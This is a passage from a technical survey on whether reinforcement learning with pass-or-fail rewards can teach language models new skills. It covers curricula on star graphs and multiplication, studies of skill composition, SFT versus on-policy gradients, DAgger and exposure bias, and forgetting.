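Prakash and Buvanesh kept the pass-or-fail reward on the final answer and looked for other ways to get training started. Their task uses a star graph, a central node with several arms. The model gets a list of the graph's edges, the centre and the tip of one arm, and has to write out the path between the two. With three arms and three nodes on each path, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct succeeded about 20% of the time before training, and it learned the task with all four methods they tested. With ten arms and ten nodes on each path, it earned no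 reward with any of them.

The first method, a variant of GRPO called Dr. GRPO, gave the model nothing to learn from, as expected. VinePPO scores individual steps. It samples three continuations from just before a step and three from just after it, and uses the difference in their success rates as the step's advantage. If no continuation succeeds, every difference is zero, so the step scores provide no information either.

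Progress Rewards also compares continuations from before and after a step, but a second policy, called the prover, writes them. The first prover, which took the best of four attempts by the base model, never succeeded either. Prakash and Buvanesh then used two trained models as provers, which could solve about 65% and 85% of the large graphs. With these provers, 50% to 60% of steps got a non-zero score, but the model in training still solved nothing, and its responses often degenerated into repeated characters. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the provers were too unlike the model. A step that lets a strong prover finish may not help a model that can't continue from it.

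The last method aims for at least one success in eight attempts, to encourage variety. Because almost every attempt failed, its updates lowered the probability of the sampled responses so strongly that the output again broke down into repetition. A strong KL penalty early in training prevented this, but the success rate stayed at zero.

Prakash and Buvanesh solved the problem by changing the data. They used smaller graphs, with five arms and five nodes on each path, for half of the training set and kept plain Dr. GRPO. The model learned to solve the small graphs and then the large ones. Practice on the small graphs explains much of this success, since the prover that solved 65% of the large graphs had trained only on small ones.

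A rough calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the model checks every arm and gets each move along an edge right with probability q. The small graph takes 20 moves and the large one 90. At q = 85%, the model solves the small graph about 4% of the time, which is often enough to learn from, but it solves the large graph only about once in two million tries. If practice on small graphs raises q to 99%, success on the large graph rises to about 40%.

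But the easier problems have to require the skills that the hard ones need. Prakash and Buvanesh also tried mixing in graphs with two arms and five nodes on each path. The model learned to look at two arms and then answer, which doesn't work when there are ten. With five arms and two nodes on each path, the target is next to the centre, so the model learned to look up one edge but not to follow an arm and come back. In both mixes, average reward levelled off at about 0.5, the average for solving all of the easy half and none of the hard half.

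DELTA made a similar comparison by training a model first on basic Manufactoria puzzles, then on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty, and finally on HAS. The model almost mastered HAS after training on REGEX, which involves matching patterns of colours, but its success rate on HAS stayed low after training on COMPR, which treats the colours as binary digits and compares numbers.

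A developer may not know in advance which easy problems will help. On star graphs, training on an equal mix of the large graphs and all three easier sizes also led the model to solve the large ones, so there was no need to pick the right size. This is encouraging, but it comes from one small model and one artificial task, and the mix included a size already known to work.

### How progress passes from easy to hard

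Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, developed a theory of when easier problems help. In their model of the task, a problem consists of a starting state and L operations to apply in order, and the reward is 1 if the final state is right. The network can already carry out any single operation but has to learn which one to apply at each step. Let Δ be roughly its chance of picking the right one. Leaving aside lucky guesses, it solves the problem with probability about Δ^L, and the learning signal is proportional to

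$$\Delta^L\,(1-\Delta)$$

The signal is weak if the model rarely gets through all L steps, and also if it has almost stopped making mistakes. In the full theory, Δ is lower on longer problems, because there are more operations to choose from. Treating it as equal for all lengths gives a simple picture:

| Δ | Signal from 5-step problems | From 15-step problems | From 45-step problems |
|---|---|---|---|
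| 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.000015 | about 10^−14 |
| 0.9 | 0.059 | 0.021 | 0.0009 |
| 0.99 | 0.0095 | 0.0086 | 0.0064 |

At first, only the five-step problems provide a useful signal. Training on them raises Δ, which brings the 15-step problems within reach, and training on those raises Δ further. Huang and colleagues call this an implicit curriculum because the model works from easy to hard although nobody ordered the problems.

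They prove that the size of the gaps matters. If each level is longer than the last by a modest factor, the longer problems start to give a strong signal while the shorter ones still do. If the gap is large, the model has almost perfected the shorter problems before the longer ones give any noticeable signal, so training goes through a long plateau and then a jump. On 45-step problems, raising Δ from 0.8 to 0.9 lifts success only from 0.004% to 0.9%, but raising it to 0.99 lifts success to 64%. A flat reward curve can therefore hide steady improvement in the individual steps.

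Without easier problems, the signal at the start shrinks exponentially with the length L once L passes a critical value. SFT avoids this in the theory because its training data includes the correct state after every step.

Experiments on multiplication are consistent with this. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct passed 90% accuracy within 100 steps when trained only on three-digit or only on four-digit numbers. When it was trained only on five-digit numbers, accuracy stayed at zero for all 1,000 steps. With a mix of every length from three to nine digits, accuracy rose sharply at one length after another, and the model solved some nine-digit problems. With only three, six and nine digits, nine-digit accuracy stayed at zero, even though these problems made up a third of the training set instead of a seventh.

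Huang and colleagues note that they varied only the length of problems. Harder problems in real training sets may also need rare knowledge or a different kind of reasoning, in which case practice on easier ones may do little. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) reports such a case. Training raised the success rate from 10% to 28% on 60 hard training problems that the model had sometimes solved, but did not improve it on 293 other hard training problems or on a separate held-out set. The ability to finish a response, which every problem requires, did carry over.

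### Do these cases refute the claim?

These experiments make it hard to defend the strong claim that on-policy training can't add skills. Qwen3-4B-Instruct went from writing no correct HAS programs to writing almost all of them correctly, without being shown a solution. But the DELTA result depended on scores for each test, which gave the model more information than a pass or fail would, and someone had to write tests on which partial success meant real progress. The process-reward theorems likewise predict that feedback on intermediate steps can remove the obstacle.

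The star-graph result is a stronger counterexample because the reward stayed pass-or-fail throughout. It is still consistent with the mechanism, because learning began on problems the model could sometimes solve. The weaker version of the claim needs to be qualified, since a model can learn to solve problems it has always failed if it also practises on problems that use the same steps and that it sometimes solves.

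The strength of each case also depends on how sure we can be that the model lacked the skill. The evidence is fairly good for HAS. If the model made 128 tries at each of the 100 held-out puzzles, it failed 12,800 times, which puts its average success rate below about 0.02%. Even at 0.02%, training would produce a success every six or seven steps. The pass-or-fail run never started to improve, so the true rate was probably lower.

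Eight failures are much weaker evidence, since a model with a success rate of 5% fails all eight attempts 66% of the time. This matters for an apparent counterexample in *Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which followed 3,795 problems on which a model's first eight attempts had all failed. The model solved about 65% of them at some point in training. But this count is cumulative, so repeated attempts raise it even if the model learns nothing. The paper's usual settings give each problem six visits of eight rollouts, which leaves 40 attempts after the first eight. A constant success rate of 2.6% would produce at least one success in 40 attempts 65% of the time. The model probably did improve, since its average share of correct attempts on these problems also rose, to about 49% on a cumulative measure.

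Their method, OM-GRPO, also replaces the pass-or-fail reward for correctness. A rollout scores more if other rollouts for the same problem reach the same answer, and it gets a further point for presenting its answer in the required format. The update applies only to tokens outside the answer. With this reward, a group of eight wrong answers can still change the model, which would be impossible in ordinary RLVR. Agreement doesn't show which answer is correct, so the improvement on failed problems probably came from better formatting and from practice on problems where the most common answer was right.

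Another method trains a model on its own written reviews of its failed attempts. *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) tested this on single software-repair tasks that Qwen3.5-4B had failed in all 64 attempts. After 40 updates, the success rate was 1.75% on one task and 3.29% on another. A model that already had those success rates before training would still have a 32% chance of failing all 64 attempts on the first task and a 12% chance on the second, so the model may already have been able to solve these tasks occasionally.

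Choosing problems based on a few samples can also exaggerate gains. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) looked at eight problems that two models had failed in all 16 attempts and a third had solved at least once. The third model's accuracy on these problems was 9.4% in the original samples but 3.6% with 256 samples per problem.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of what "never" means. It uses small models trained from scratch on puzzle games, which let the researchers control how often the models had seen a skill. A tool such as a key usually opens a chest but sometimes jams, and in some games the lock has changed and only another tool works. A good player switches tools after a couple of failures. When the games used for pre-training rarely showed this switch, each GRPO run tended to learn it for all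 nine kinds of obstacle or for none. Of 210 runs, 53 learned all nine and 138 learned none.

The best predictor of whether a run would learn the skill was the expected number of groups in which at least one rollout switched and won, calculated from the base model before training. About 10 such groups gave a run a 10% chance of learning the skill, 35 gave it a 50% chance, and 80 gave it a 90% chance. These thresholds shift with the learning rate, the optimiser and the size of the model, so they don't carry over directly to large language models. With the same total number of attempts, groups of 4 or 16 led to learning in nine runs out of ten, while groups of 256 did so in only one out of ten, because extra successes in the same group add little.

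The model also applied the skill to cases it had never practised. In one run, it never tried the alternative tool on one kind of obstacle, yet its probability of switching to that tool on those obstacles rose by 93 percentage points, because it had learned to switch after failing on other kinds.

When the switch appeared in only one of every 232 relevant decisions in the pre-training games, no run learned it on the standard budget. Training made the switch even rarer because the familiar tool kept earning rewards. With four or eight times the budget, 15 of 20 runs learned it. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues estimate that if the switch were another ten times rarer, a run would need about 40 times the standard budget to have a 50% chance of learning it.

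## Building new skills out of old ones

A model may fail at a task even though it can do every part of it. For example, it might reliably reverse a word or delete its vowels, yet fail when a prompt asks for both in turn. If practice with a pass-or-fail reward can teach the combination, then on-policy training adds a skill in a meaningful sense, because nobody has shown the model how to do it. This is probably the best case for the view that such training does more than sharpen existing skills.

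### Functions with meaningless names

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, built a task that could not have appeared in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's pre-training data. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters, for example by removing repeated neighbours or appending the string's mirror image, and gave them uninformative names such as func_16. The model first learned the functions one at a time, working out the output from a function's code and an input. The researchers kept the correct responses, deleted the code from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on about 116,000 of these examples, so that it had to recall what each function does from its name alone. Training a model on its own correct responses is called rejection fine-tuning (RFT).

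In the second stage, Yuan and colleagues trained the model on nested functions such as func_2(func_16(x)), using a variant of GRPO with 16 rollouts per problem and a pass-or-fail reward. They used only some of the functions in this stage and tested the model on combinations of the others. A problem's level is the number of functions it nests, so func_2(func_16(x)) is Level 2.

| Second stage of training | Level 2 accuracy | Level 3 accuracy |
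|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Below 25% | Near 0% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |
| RFT on pairs | 15% | At most 2.6% |

Practice on pairs also raised accuracy on Level 4 from about 1% to 15%, so the model had learned something more general than how to handle two functions. Its errors on Level 3 problems also changed, according to Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro, which sorted the responses by type of error. Before the second stage, more than half of the responses ignored the nesting, for example by applying one function and stopping. After reinforcement learning on pairs, none did, and the most common error was misapplying a single function.

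Each round of RFT sampled new responses from the latest model, so it and GRPO both learned from the model's own text. But RFT discards failures and treats all correct responses alike, whereas GRPO also makes failures less likely and gives rare successes the most weight. The learning rates also differed by a factor of 20. Comparing them therefore doesn't show how well the model would learn from somebody else's solutions. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) comes closer to testing this. A small Llama model scored 10% on the paper's zero-shot test after SFT on combined problems, and 37% after SFT on the component skills followed by reinforcement learning on combined problems.

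On Levels 1 and 2, Yuan and colleagues found that the starting model narrowed the gap as both models got more tries, as expected from sharpening. But on Level 5, a model that had practised on single functions and pairs led by 4 points with one try and by about 25 points with 1,024. Lucky guesses can't explain this lead as they might on the AIME, because a random string is almost never correct. Yuan and colleagues suspect earlier studies missed such gains because their base models could already solve most of the test problems given enough tries.

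The skill also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. For instance, it can make 99 from 95, 14 and 18 as 95 + 18 − 14. A model that had learned the basics of Countdown through RFT solved 17% of three-number puzzles. A model that had also practised nested string functions solved 35%, without any reinforcement learning on Countdown. A model that had practised nested functions but never learned the basics of Countdown failed completely.

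This skill may not be entirely new. The starting model already solved about 5% of Level 3 problems and could solve many pairs with enough tries, so practice had successes to reinforce. Llama's pre-training data also included a great deal of nested code. Fine-tuning on 116,000 examples with one function each may have taught the model to stop after one, in which case practice on pairs partly restored an ability that fine-tuning had hidden.

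*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* avoids this doubt by pre-training a model from scratch on chains of simple rules for rewriting symbols. When rewarded only for the final answer, the model first became more reliable at single steps, then began to merge several steps into one valid shortcut, which it reused elsewhere. It solved held-out problems that the pre-trained model rarely solved even with far more samples. RFT improved early and then levelled off, and it produced many invalid shortcuts. Qwen3-4B showed a similar gain when it practised simplifying logic circuits. After training, it found compact solutions within 16 tries that it had rarely produced in 1,024 tries before. But the new strategies appeared only if pre-training had organised the single steps into procedures that practice could later compress.

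Some combinations of skills are harder to learn than others. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) represented each Countdown solution as a tree, with a branch for each part of the calculation. Models learned balanced trees before lopsided ones and could handle some shapes they had not practised. They remained unreliable on trees with most of the calculation on the right, perhaps because a model that writes from left to right must commit to the first number before it has worked out the rest.

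### Practising only the parts

Yuan and colleagues' model learned almost nothing about nesting functions from reinforcement learning on single functions. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) found a similar result in mathematics in *OMEGA*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 1,000 problems that each required one of two skills, then tested it on problems that required both. Accuracy on the separate skills rose strongly, often to more than 69%, while accuracy on the combined problems typically rose by about 6 points or less.

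One pair of skills brought no improvement at all. The model practised finding the greatest common divisor of whole numbers and finding the real roots of polynomials. The test then asked for the greatest common divisor of two polynomials, such as

$$x^5+x^3-x^2-1 \quad\text{and}\quad x^4-3x^2-4$$

The two polynomials share the factor x² + 1, but it has no real roots, so a model that only lists the real roots (1 for the first polynomial, 2 and −2 for the second) will miss it. To find it, the model has to notice that a method for whole numbers also works for polynomials. Sun and colleagues deliberately chose such problems, which demand much more than applying one function after another. The best pairs of skills gained 7.5 and 15 points, and replacing either skill with a related one reduced the gain.

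Even simple sequences of operations are hard to learn by practising each operation alone. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with data structures such as heaps and search trees. They trained some models on single operations, such as inserting one number into a tree, and others on whole sequences. Training on single operations gave little or no help with sequences, especially when insertions and deletions alternated. Training on sequences improved performance on both sequences and single operations.

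He and colleagues offer two reasons: errors compound over a long sequence, and a model that practises single operations never has to continue from the states its own earlier steps produce.

### Showing some combinations first

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, found a case where even practice on combined problems didn't help until the model had seen some worked examples. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct arithmetic modulo 11, in which numbers wrap round to 0 after 10, and replaced the numbers with arbitrary labels. In an evaluation problem, the model applies a list of operations to a known number. In an inversion problem, it gets the result and has to recover the starting number. A combined problem chains several of these, with each answer used in the next part.

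Two versions of the model were trained with SFT on separate evaluation and inversion problems. For one version, the SFT data also included composed problems with two parts of one step each. Both versions were then trained with GRPO on problems with three to five parts, some of which had more than one step. The version trained on two-part examples improved substantially, and the other didn't improve at all.

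A lack of reward may not have caused this failure. There are only 11 possible answers, so if the model guessed at random, about 53% of groups of eight rollouts would contain a correct answer. But rewarding these correct guesses would only reinforce guessing.

A second experiment with the same arithmetic shows a similar limit. The model can reason forwards, from the first operation to the last, or backwards. After SFT on backward solutions only, GRPO on problems with six to nine steps raised its accuracy on inversion problems from 39% to 96%, but accuracy on evaluation problems stayed at 12%, close to the 9% expected from guessing. A model trained on both methods, assigned to problems at random, learned which to use on which problems, and its overall accuracy rose from 47% to 96%. Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that practice selected and improved the strategies in the SFT data, and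 they saw no new ones emerge.

Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, report an even firmer limit. Their task uses 119 operations on coloured grids. The model sees three pairs of input and output grids and must write the program that turns each input into its output. Qwen3-8B could not do this before fine-tuning. After SFT on one-operation programs, it solved none of 500 two-operation tasks with 512 tries at each, and GRPO left pass@64 at 1% or less.

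Adding 100 two-operation examples to the SFT data raised pass@64 to about 18%, but only if one operation couldn't solve them. Flipping a grid left to right and then top to bottom, for example, is the same as a half-turn, which is already a single operation. With 100 examples that had such shortcuts, pass@64 stayed below 1%. When the programs needed two operations but Ma and Anand hadn't chosen the grids to rule out simpler explanations, pass@64 reached only 7%.

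GRPO then added little. It raised pass@64 by about 2 points, made no detectable difference with 512 tries, and didn't help with three-operation programs. Giving partial credit for correct pieces of a program or for matching some of the grids made no detectable difference either.

### Two operations on five digits

*Primitives and Paths* varies what the model knows before reinforcement learning begins. The task uses two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, so 48213 becomes 82134. G adds 3 to the first digit and drops any carry, so 82134 becomes 12134. Each problem gives a sequence of two to four operations that includes both F and G. The reward is 1 only if every intermediate string is right, so a correct guess at the final answer gets no reward.

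SFT taught some versions of each model only F and others both F and G, one operation at a time. Some versions also saw 100 or 300 composed examples. All of them then went through the same 150 updates with GRPO. The results for Qwen3-1.7B on 150 held-out problems, averaged over three runs after training, were:

| Taught separately | Composed examples | pass@1 before → after | pass@64 before → after |
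|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F | 100 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F | 300 | 0.3% → 17.2% | 3.3% → 37.6% |
| F and G | 0 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G | 100 | 6.4% → 45.2% | 18.0% → 48.2% |
| F and G | 300 | 75.1% → 98.8% | 89.3% → 100% |

With no composed examples, the model performed F and G perfectly on their own but never in sequence, and practice didn't help. A hundred composed examples were enough for practice to start helping. Pass@64 rose along with pass@1, so training also widened the range of problems the model could solve within 64 tries. Afterwards, the model solved hardly more problems in 64 tries than in one, which suggests that it almost always solved some problems and almost never solved the rest, or that it almost always succeeded in some runs and almost never in others.

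Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct also learned nothing when it knew both operations but had seen no composed examples. In the same condition, Google's Gemma-3-1B went from 0% to 48%, probably because it had a few successes to learn from. According to the training logs, it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 tries before GRPO.

The test before training missed this because it was too small. If 6 in 2,000 problems are solvable within 64 tries, a random set of 150 contains none of them about 64% of the time. This explanation came after the result, though, and there is no matching count for the two Qwen models. Still, it fits the earlier experiments, where a handful of rare successes could determine whether a run learned the skill.

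### Three starting points

*Primitives and Paths* proposes measuring, before reinforcement learning, whether complete solutions lie within the model's effective support and how reliably the model can carry out each part of a solution on its own (primitive coverage). Together, the two measurements define three regimes.

In the amplification regime, the model can do the parts and sometimes produces whole solutions. Ordinary reinforcement learning with an outcome reward should work, mostly by making those solutions more common. The version of Qwen3-1.7B with both operations and 300 composed examples started in this regime.

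In the composition-limited regime, the model can do each part of a task but rarely or never puts the parts together. Practice can still succeed if the model produces a few complete solutions, as Gemma did. Otherwise it needs examples that combine the parts, easier problems, hints, or rewards for intermediate steps.

In the acquisition-limited regime, the model lacks at least one component skill or performs it unreliably, and it rarely or never produces a complete solution. It first needs to learn that skill through SFT, mid-training or distillation.

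The boundaries aren't sharp. A developer has to set the thresholds to suit the computing budget, and should do so before seeing the results.

To measure effective support, the developer computes pass@k with the largest affordable k and checks some of the successes for sound reasoning. To measure primitive coverage, the developer breaks a correct solution into steps and tests each one separately, supplying the intermediate result and naming the operation to perform. If the model performs step j correctly with probability q_j, primitive coverage is

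$$\hat{c} = \min_j q_j$$

because one unreliable step can spoil the whole solution.

A third test gives the model the first t steps of a correct solution and measures how often it finishes the rest. A large improvement over its unaided success rate suggests that it has trouble putting the steps together. But some improvement is inevitable, because fewer steps remain. A model that gets each of ten steps right 80% of the time succeeds 11% of the time unaided and 33% of the time when given the first five, even if it has no particular trouble combining them.

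Primitive coverage can also mislead. The version of Qwen3-1.7B trained on G only within 300 composed examples used it correctly in some full solutions, yet scored 0% when tested on G alone. *Primitives and Paths* acknowledges that its experiments don't yet show that primitive coverage predicts anything that effective support doesn't already predict. The experiments also cover only three small models and one artificial task.

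### When a right answer points to the right steps

Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, study the theory of this problem. Their model already knows a fixed set of operations and only has to learn which one to choose at each of S steps. For each operation at each step, they define the task-advantage ratio:

$$\rho = \frac{\Pr(\text{success} \mid \text{the model chooses this operation})}{\Pr(\text{success} \mid \text{it chooses another})}$$

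They prove that training on successful attempts favours the operation, on average, if ρ is above 1, and works against it if ρ is below 1. Suppose the correct operation at every step has a ratio of at least 1 + α, every other operation has a ratio below 1, and this stays true as the model improves. The number of training steps needed then grows roughly in proportion to

$$\left(1+\frac{1}{\alpha}\right) S^2$$

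so doubling the length of the chain takes about four times as many training steps, instead of exponentially more.

This count leaves out the sampling needed to find successful attempts. Each training step uses only successful attempts, and the algorithm keeps sampling until it has enough of them. If a model chooses at random between two options at each step of a 20-step chain, and every wrong choice halves the chance of success, then α is at least 1 and about one attempt in 315 succeeds. If each wrong choice instead cuts the chance of success to a hundredth, α is at least 99 and the theorem guarantees faster learning, but only about one attempt in 860,000 succeeds.

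A model can also succeed often and learn almost nothing from it. In the parity problem, the model gets d numbers, each +1 or −1, and has to multiply together a hidden subset of them. It goes through the list and decides whether to include each number. Any wrong subset still gives the right answer half the time, so a correct choice helps only if all the other choices are correct too. For a model that starts by choosing at random, α is 1/2^(d−1), or about two in a million for 20 numbers. Barzilai and colleagues expect this difficulty to be less severe in ordinary reasoning problems, where a mistake usually lowers the chance of a right answer.

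In one small example, what the model learns from practice depends on its starting probabilities. The prompt is 1 or 2, with equal probability, and the model writes two more digits. Writing 1, 1 always earns the reward. Writing 2, 2 earns it only if the prompt was 1, and mixed answers never do. Let p be the model's chance of writing 1 at each step. If its first digit is 1, it succeeds with probability p, and if its first digit is 2, it succeeds with probability (1 − p)/2. Starting with 1 is therefore more likely to succeed only if p is above 1/3.

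Barzilai and colleagues prove that, with very large batches, training leads to perfect success if p starts above 1/3 and to a success rate of one half if it starts below. At p = 0.3, the model learns the wrong answer even though about a third of its attempts succeed and earn reward from the start. The proof treats operations as fixed, so it doesn't cover cases where practice improves the operations themselves.

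### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how often each model could solve combined problems before practice. Yuan and colleagues' model could already solve many pairs given enough tries. Ma and Anand's model failed 256,000 times in a row, which puts its average success rate below about one in 85,000. At that rate, 64 rollouts on each of 500 two-operation tasks would produce less than one success on average. Ma and Anand point to pre-training, which had given their model no experience with the grid language.

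Whether a model learns to combine skills also depends on which problems it practises. OMEGA's models practised only separate skills, and Yuan and colleagues' model also failed to learn nesting that way, so the two results need not conflict. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that their result is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' string experiment, but their model started with combinations of three to five parts, whereas Yuan and colleagues' model practised on pairs. A model that has never combined two parts is unlikely to manage three, so adding two-part problems to Krishnamurthy and colleagues' practice set would have made the comparison closer. Similarly, models in the multiplication experiments did not learn to solve long problems when the gap from the shorter ones was too wide.

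The tasks also differ in how much of the solution the prompt provides. The string functions, the modular arithmetic and the five-digit problems all state which operations to apply and in what order. In Ma and Anand's task, the model has to work this out itself. With 119 operations there are more than 14,000 ordered pairs, before counting the different inputs each can take. In the main experiments, the model also had to write its program without reasoning first. Many math problems also require the solver to find the method.

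There is less evidence that practice can teach a model to find combinations for itself. Countdown requires some search, and practice on strings doubled the model's success rate on three-number puzzles. However, the model still solved only about 6% of four-number puzzles. *RL Grokking Recipe* contrasts its success in combining simulation skills with OMEGA's weak results, and suggests that coding skills are easier to combine than mathematical ones.

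## What fixed examples can teach, and what they cost

Training on a hundred worked examples enabled Ma and Anand's model to solve some two-operation grid tasks, which it had never done by sampling alone. SFT can do this because it doesn't require the model to sample a correct answer first. But training on text that the model would not have written also has drawbacks.

### One token under both methods

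Suppose a solution depends on a single token. Let p be the model's probability for the right token and z that token's logit. SFT maximises log p. On-policy training with a reward of 1 for the right token maximises the expected reward, which is p itself. The gradients on z are

$$\text{SFT:}\quad \frac{d \log p}{dz} = 1-p \qquad\qquad \text{On-policy:}\quad \frac{dp}{dz} = p(1-p)$$

| Probability p of the right token | SFT gradient | Expected on-policy gradient |
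|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| One in a million | about 1 | about 0.000001 |

If each update adds the gradient to z and leaves the other logits unchanged, SFT needs about 15 updates to raise the right token's probability from one in a million to 50%. On-policy training needs about a million, assuming every update equals the average gradient. In a real run, nearly every update would be zero, and about one in a million would be as large as an SFT update. GRPO gives rare successes a larger advantage, but with groups of eight this raises the average gradient by a factor of only about 2.6.

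The gap is just as wide when no single step is rare. In the earlier example of a ten-step problem, where the model has a 25% chance of getting each step right, SFT provides a target at every step, so the gradient at each one is 0.75. With an outcome reward, the expected gradient at each step is about 0.0000007.

*The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) cites a proof that SFT amounts to a policy gradient with a hidden reward of 1/p for each example token, where p is the probability the model gives that token. SFT therefore updates the model most strongly on the tokens to which it gave the lowest probability, which may express a key idea but may also be part of an odd phrase or a typing error. Dynamic fine-tuning (DFT) removes this weighting by multiplying each token's update by p. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, ordinary SFT lowered the AIME 2024 score from 6.7% to 2.5%, while DFT raised it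 to 8.6%. But DFT also turns the SFT gradient, 1 − p, into the on-policy gradient, p(1 − p), so it should be as slow as on-policy learning to teach a token that the model never produces.

### Errors that build on one another

During SFT, the model predicts each token from a correct beginning that someone else wrote. In use, it has to continue from its own text, mistakes included. Robotics researchers met this problem long ago in behaviour cloning. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe how bad it can get. Suppose a learner picks the wrong action with probability ε in the situations an expert encounters, and a task takes T steps. If each step costs at most 1, the learner's total cost can exceed the expert's by as much as

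$$T^2\varepsilon$$

The chance of a first mistake is at most ε at each of T steps. That mistake can put the learner in an unfamiliar situation where it gets all the remaining steps wrong, up to T, so the expected number of mistakes is at most εT². With ε = 0.1% and T = 100, a learner that recovered after each mistake would average 0.1 mistakes per task. If every step after the first mistake goes wrong, the average is about 5, and doubling the length of the task nearly quadruples it. Some problems do behave this way, so the bound is tight.

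Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Record the expert doing the task, and train a policy to imitate it.
2. Let the trained policy do the task, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the data set, train a new policy on all of it, and return to step 2.

In DAgger, the learner's actions determine which situations enter the data, and the expert supplies the right actions. The learner's performance gap relative to the expert then grows roughly as uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the gap if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the gap grows only in proportion to T. If a mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T, and DAgger's guarantee is no better than behaviour cloning's.

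In the racing game Super Tux Kart, training on more laps by a human driver didn't reduce how often the kart fell off the track. The laps were all very similar and rarely showed how to recover from a bad position. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the data contained no examples of getting free.

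Reading handwritten words letter by letter is closer to writing text, because each guess can help with the next. A model given the correct previous letter throughout ordinary supervised training identified 83.6% of letters, while a model trained with DAgger identified 85.5%. The benefit was small, probably because the previous guess was only a small part of the input.

In language modelling, the mismatch between training on someone else's text and continuing one's own is called exposure bias, which *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* (2026) links to DAgger. Some direct evidence of it comes from *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026), in which a small Qwen model trained on a larger model's solutions diverged further from its teacher as the reasoning got longer. The teacher's predictions also became less reliable on text the student had written, which limits any remedy like DAgger. *Adversarial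 Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading* (2026) measured the effect in a model that generates stock-market messages instead of ordinary text. Over 500 messages, the gap between generated and real sequences grew 3.1-fold. More next-token training didn't slow this growth, but feedback on whole sequences reduced it by 26%.

Still, the quadratic bound describes a worst case, and errors don't always compound. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) points out that multiplying a fixed success rate over every token is accurate only if errors are independent, and that error rates sometimes fall later in a response. A model that checks its work can also correct a mistake, which no one did in the kart's training examples. Fixed examples can teach this too if they include mistakes and recoveries.

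### Forgetting

Training on new text can also damage skills the model already has. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, compared how much SFT and reinforcement learning do this. They used four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, all of which could already follow instructions. Each model trained on one target task: following precise instructions (IFEval), answering general-knowledge questions (MMLU) or solving Countdown puzzles. The researchers then tested it on the other two tasks, a mathematics benchmark and two safety benchmarks. The SFT examples were correct responses from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and reinforcement learning used GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward. For the two larger models, the changes in percentage points were:

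| Model and target task | SFT: gain on target | SFT: average loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain on target | GRPO: average loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
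| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

SFT taught instruction-following better than GRPO did, but it did far more damage to the model's other abilities, while GRPO did almost none. This is consistent with the earlier evidence that reinforcement learning narrows the range of problems a model can solve, because that loss appears only when the model gets many tries at a problem, and mostly on the kind of task it practised.

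To find the cause, Chen and colleagues removed GRPO's KL penalty, which made little difference in most cases. REINFORCE, which they ran without advantages, taught the model less than GRPO did but also caused little forgetting. Fresh data made the difference. SFT on correct responses that the starting model had written still caused severe forgetting, because the model changed during training while the data stayed the same. When the researchers had the current model write new responses before each pass through the prompts, SFT caused little or no forgetting and reached about the same accuracy or better on the target task. This takes much less compute than sampling at every step, but it still depends on the model sometimes succeeding.

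Their explanation uses two versions of the KL divergence between a target distribution π* and the model π:

$$\text{forward: } \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\left[\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi(y)}\right] \qquad \text{reverse: } \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}\right]$$

SFT minimises the forward KL, which is large when the model gives little probability to outputs in the target distribution. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises the reverse KL, which is large when the model produces outputs that are unlikely under the target. The reverse KL lets a model drop part of the target distribution and concentrate on the rest, which might suggest that reinforcement learning forgets more.

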